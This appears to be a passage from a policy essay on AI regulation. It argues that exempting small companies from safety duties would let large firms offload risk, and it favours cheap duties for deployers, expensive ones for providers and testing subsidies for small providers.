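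Exempting small companies would be a poor answer to the worry about competition. It would reward large firms for having a smaller firm do the dangerous work, as Shell and the chemical companies tried to do. It would be better to give small deployers cheap duties, such as checking permissions, and put the expensive ones on the provider, which can spread the cost over all its customers. Small model providers would still be at a disadvantage. A subsidy for testing would help them and, unlike an exemption, leave them with a reason to make their models safe.
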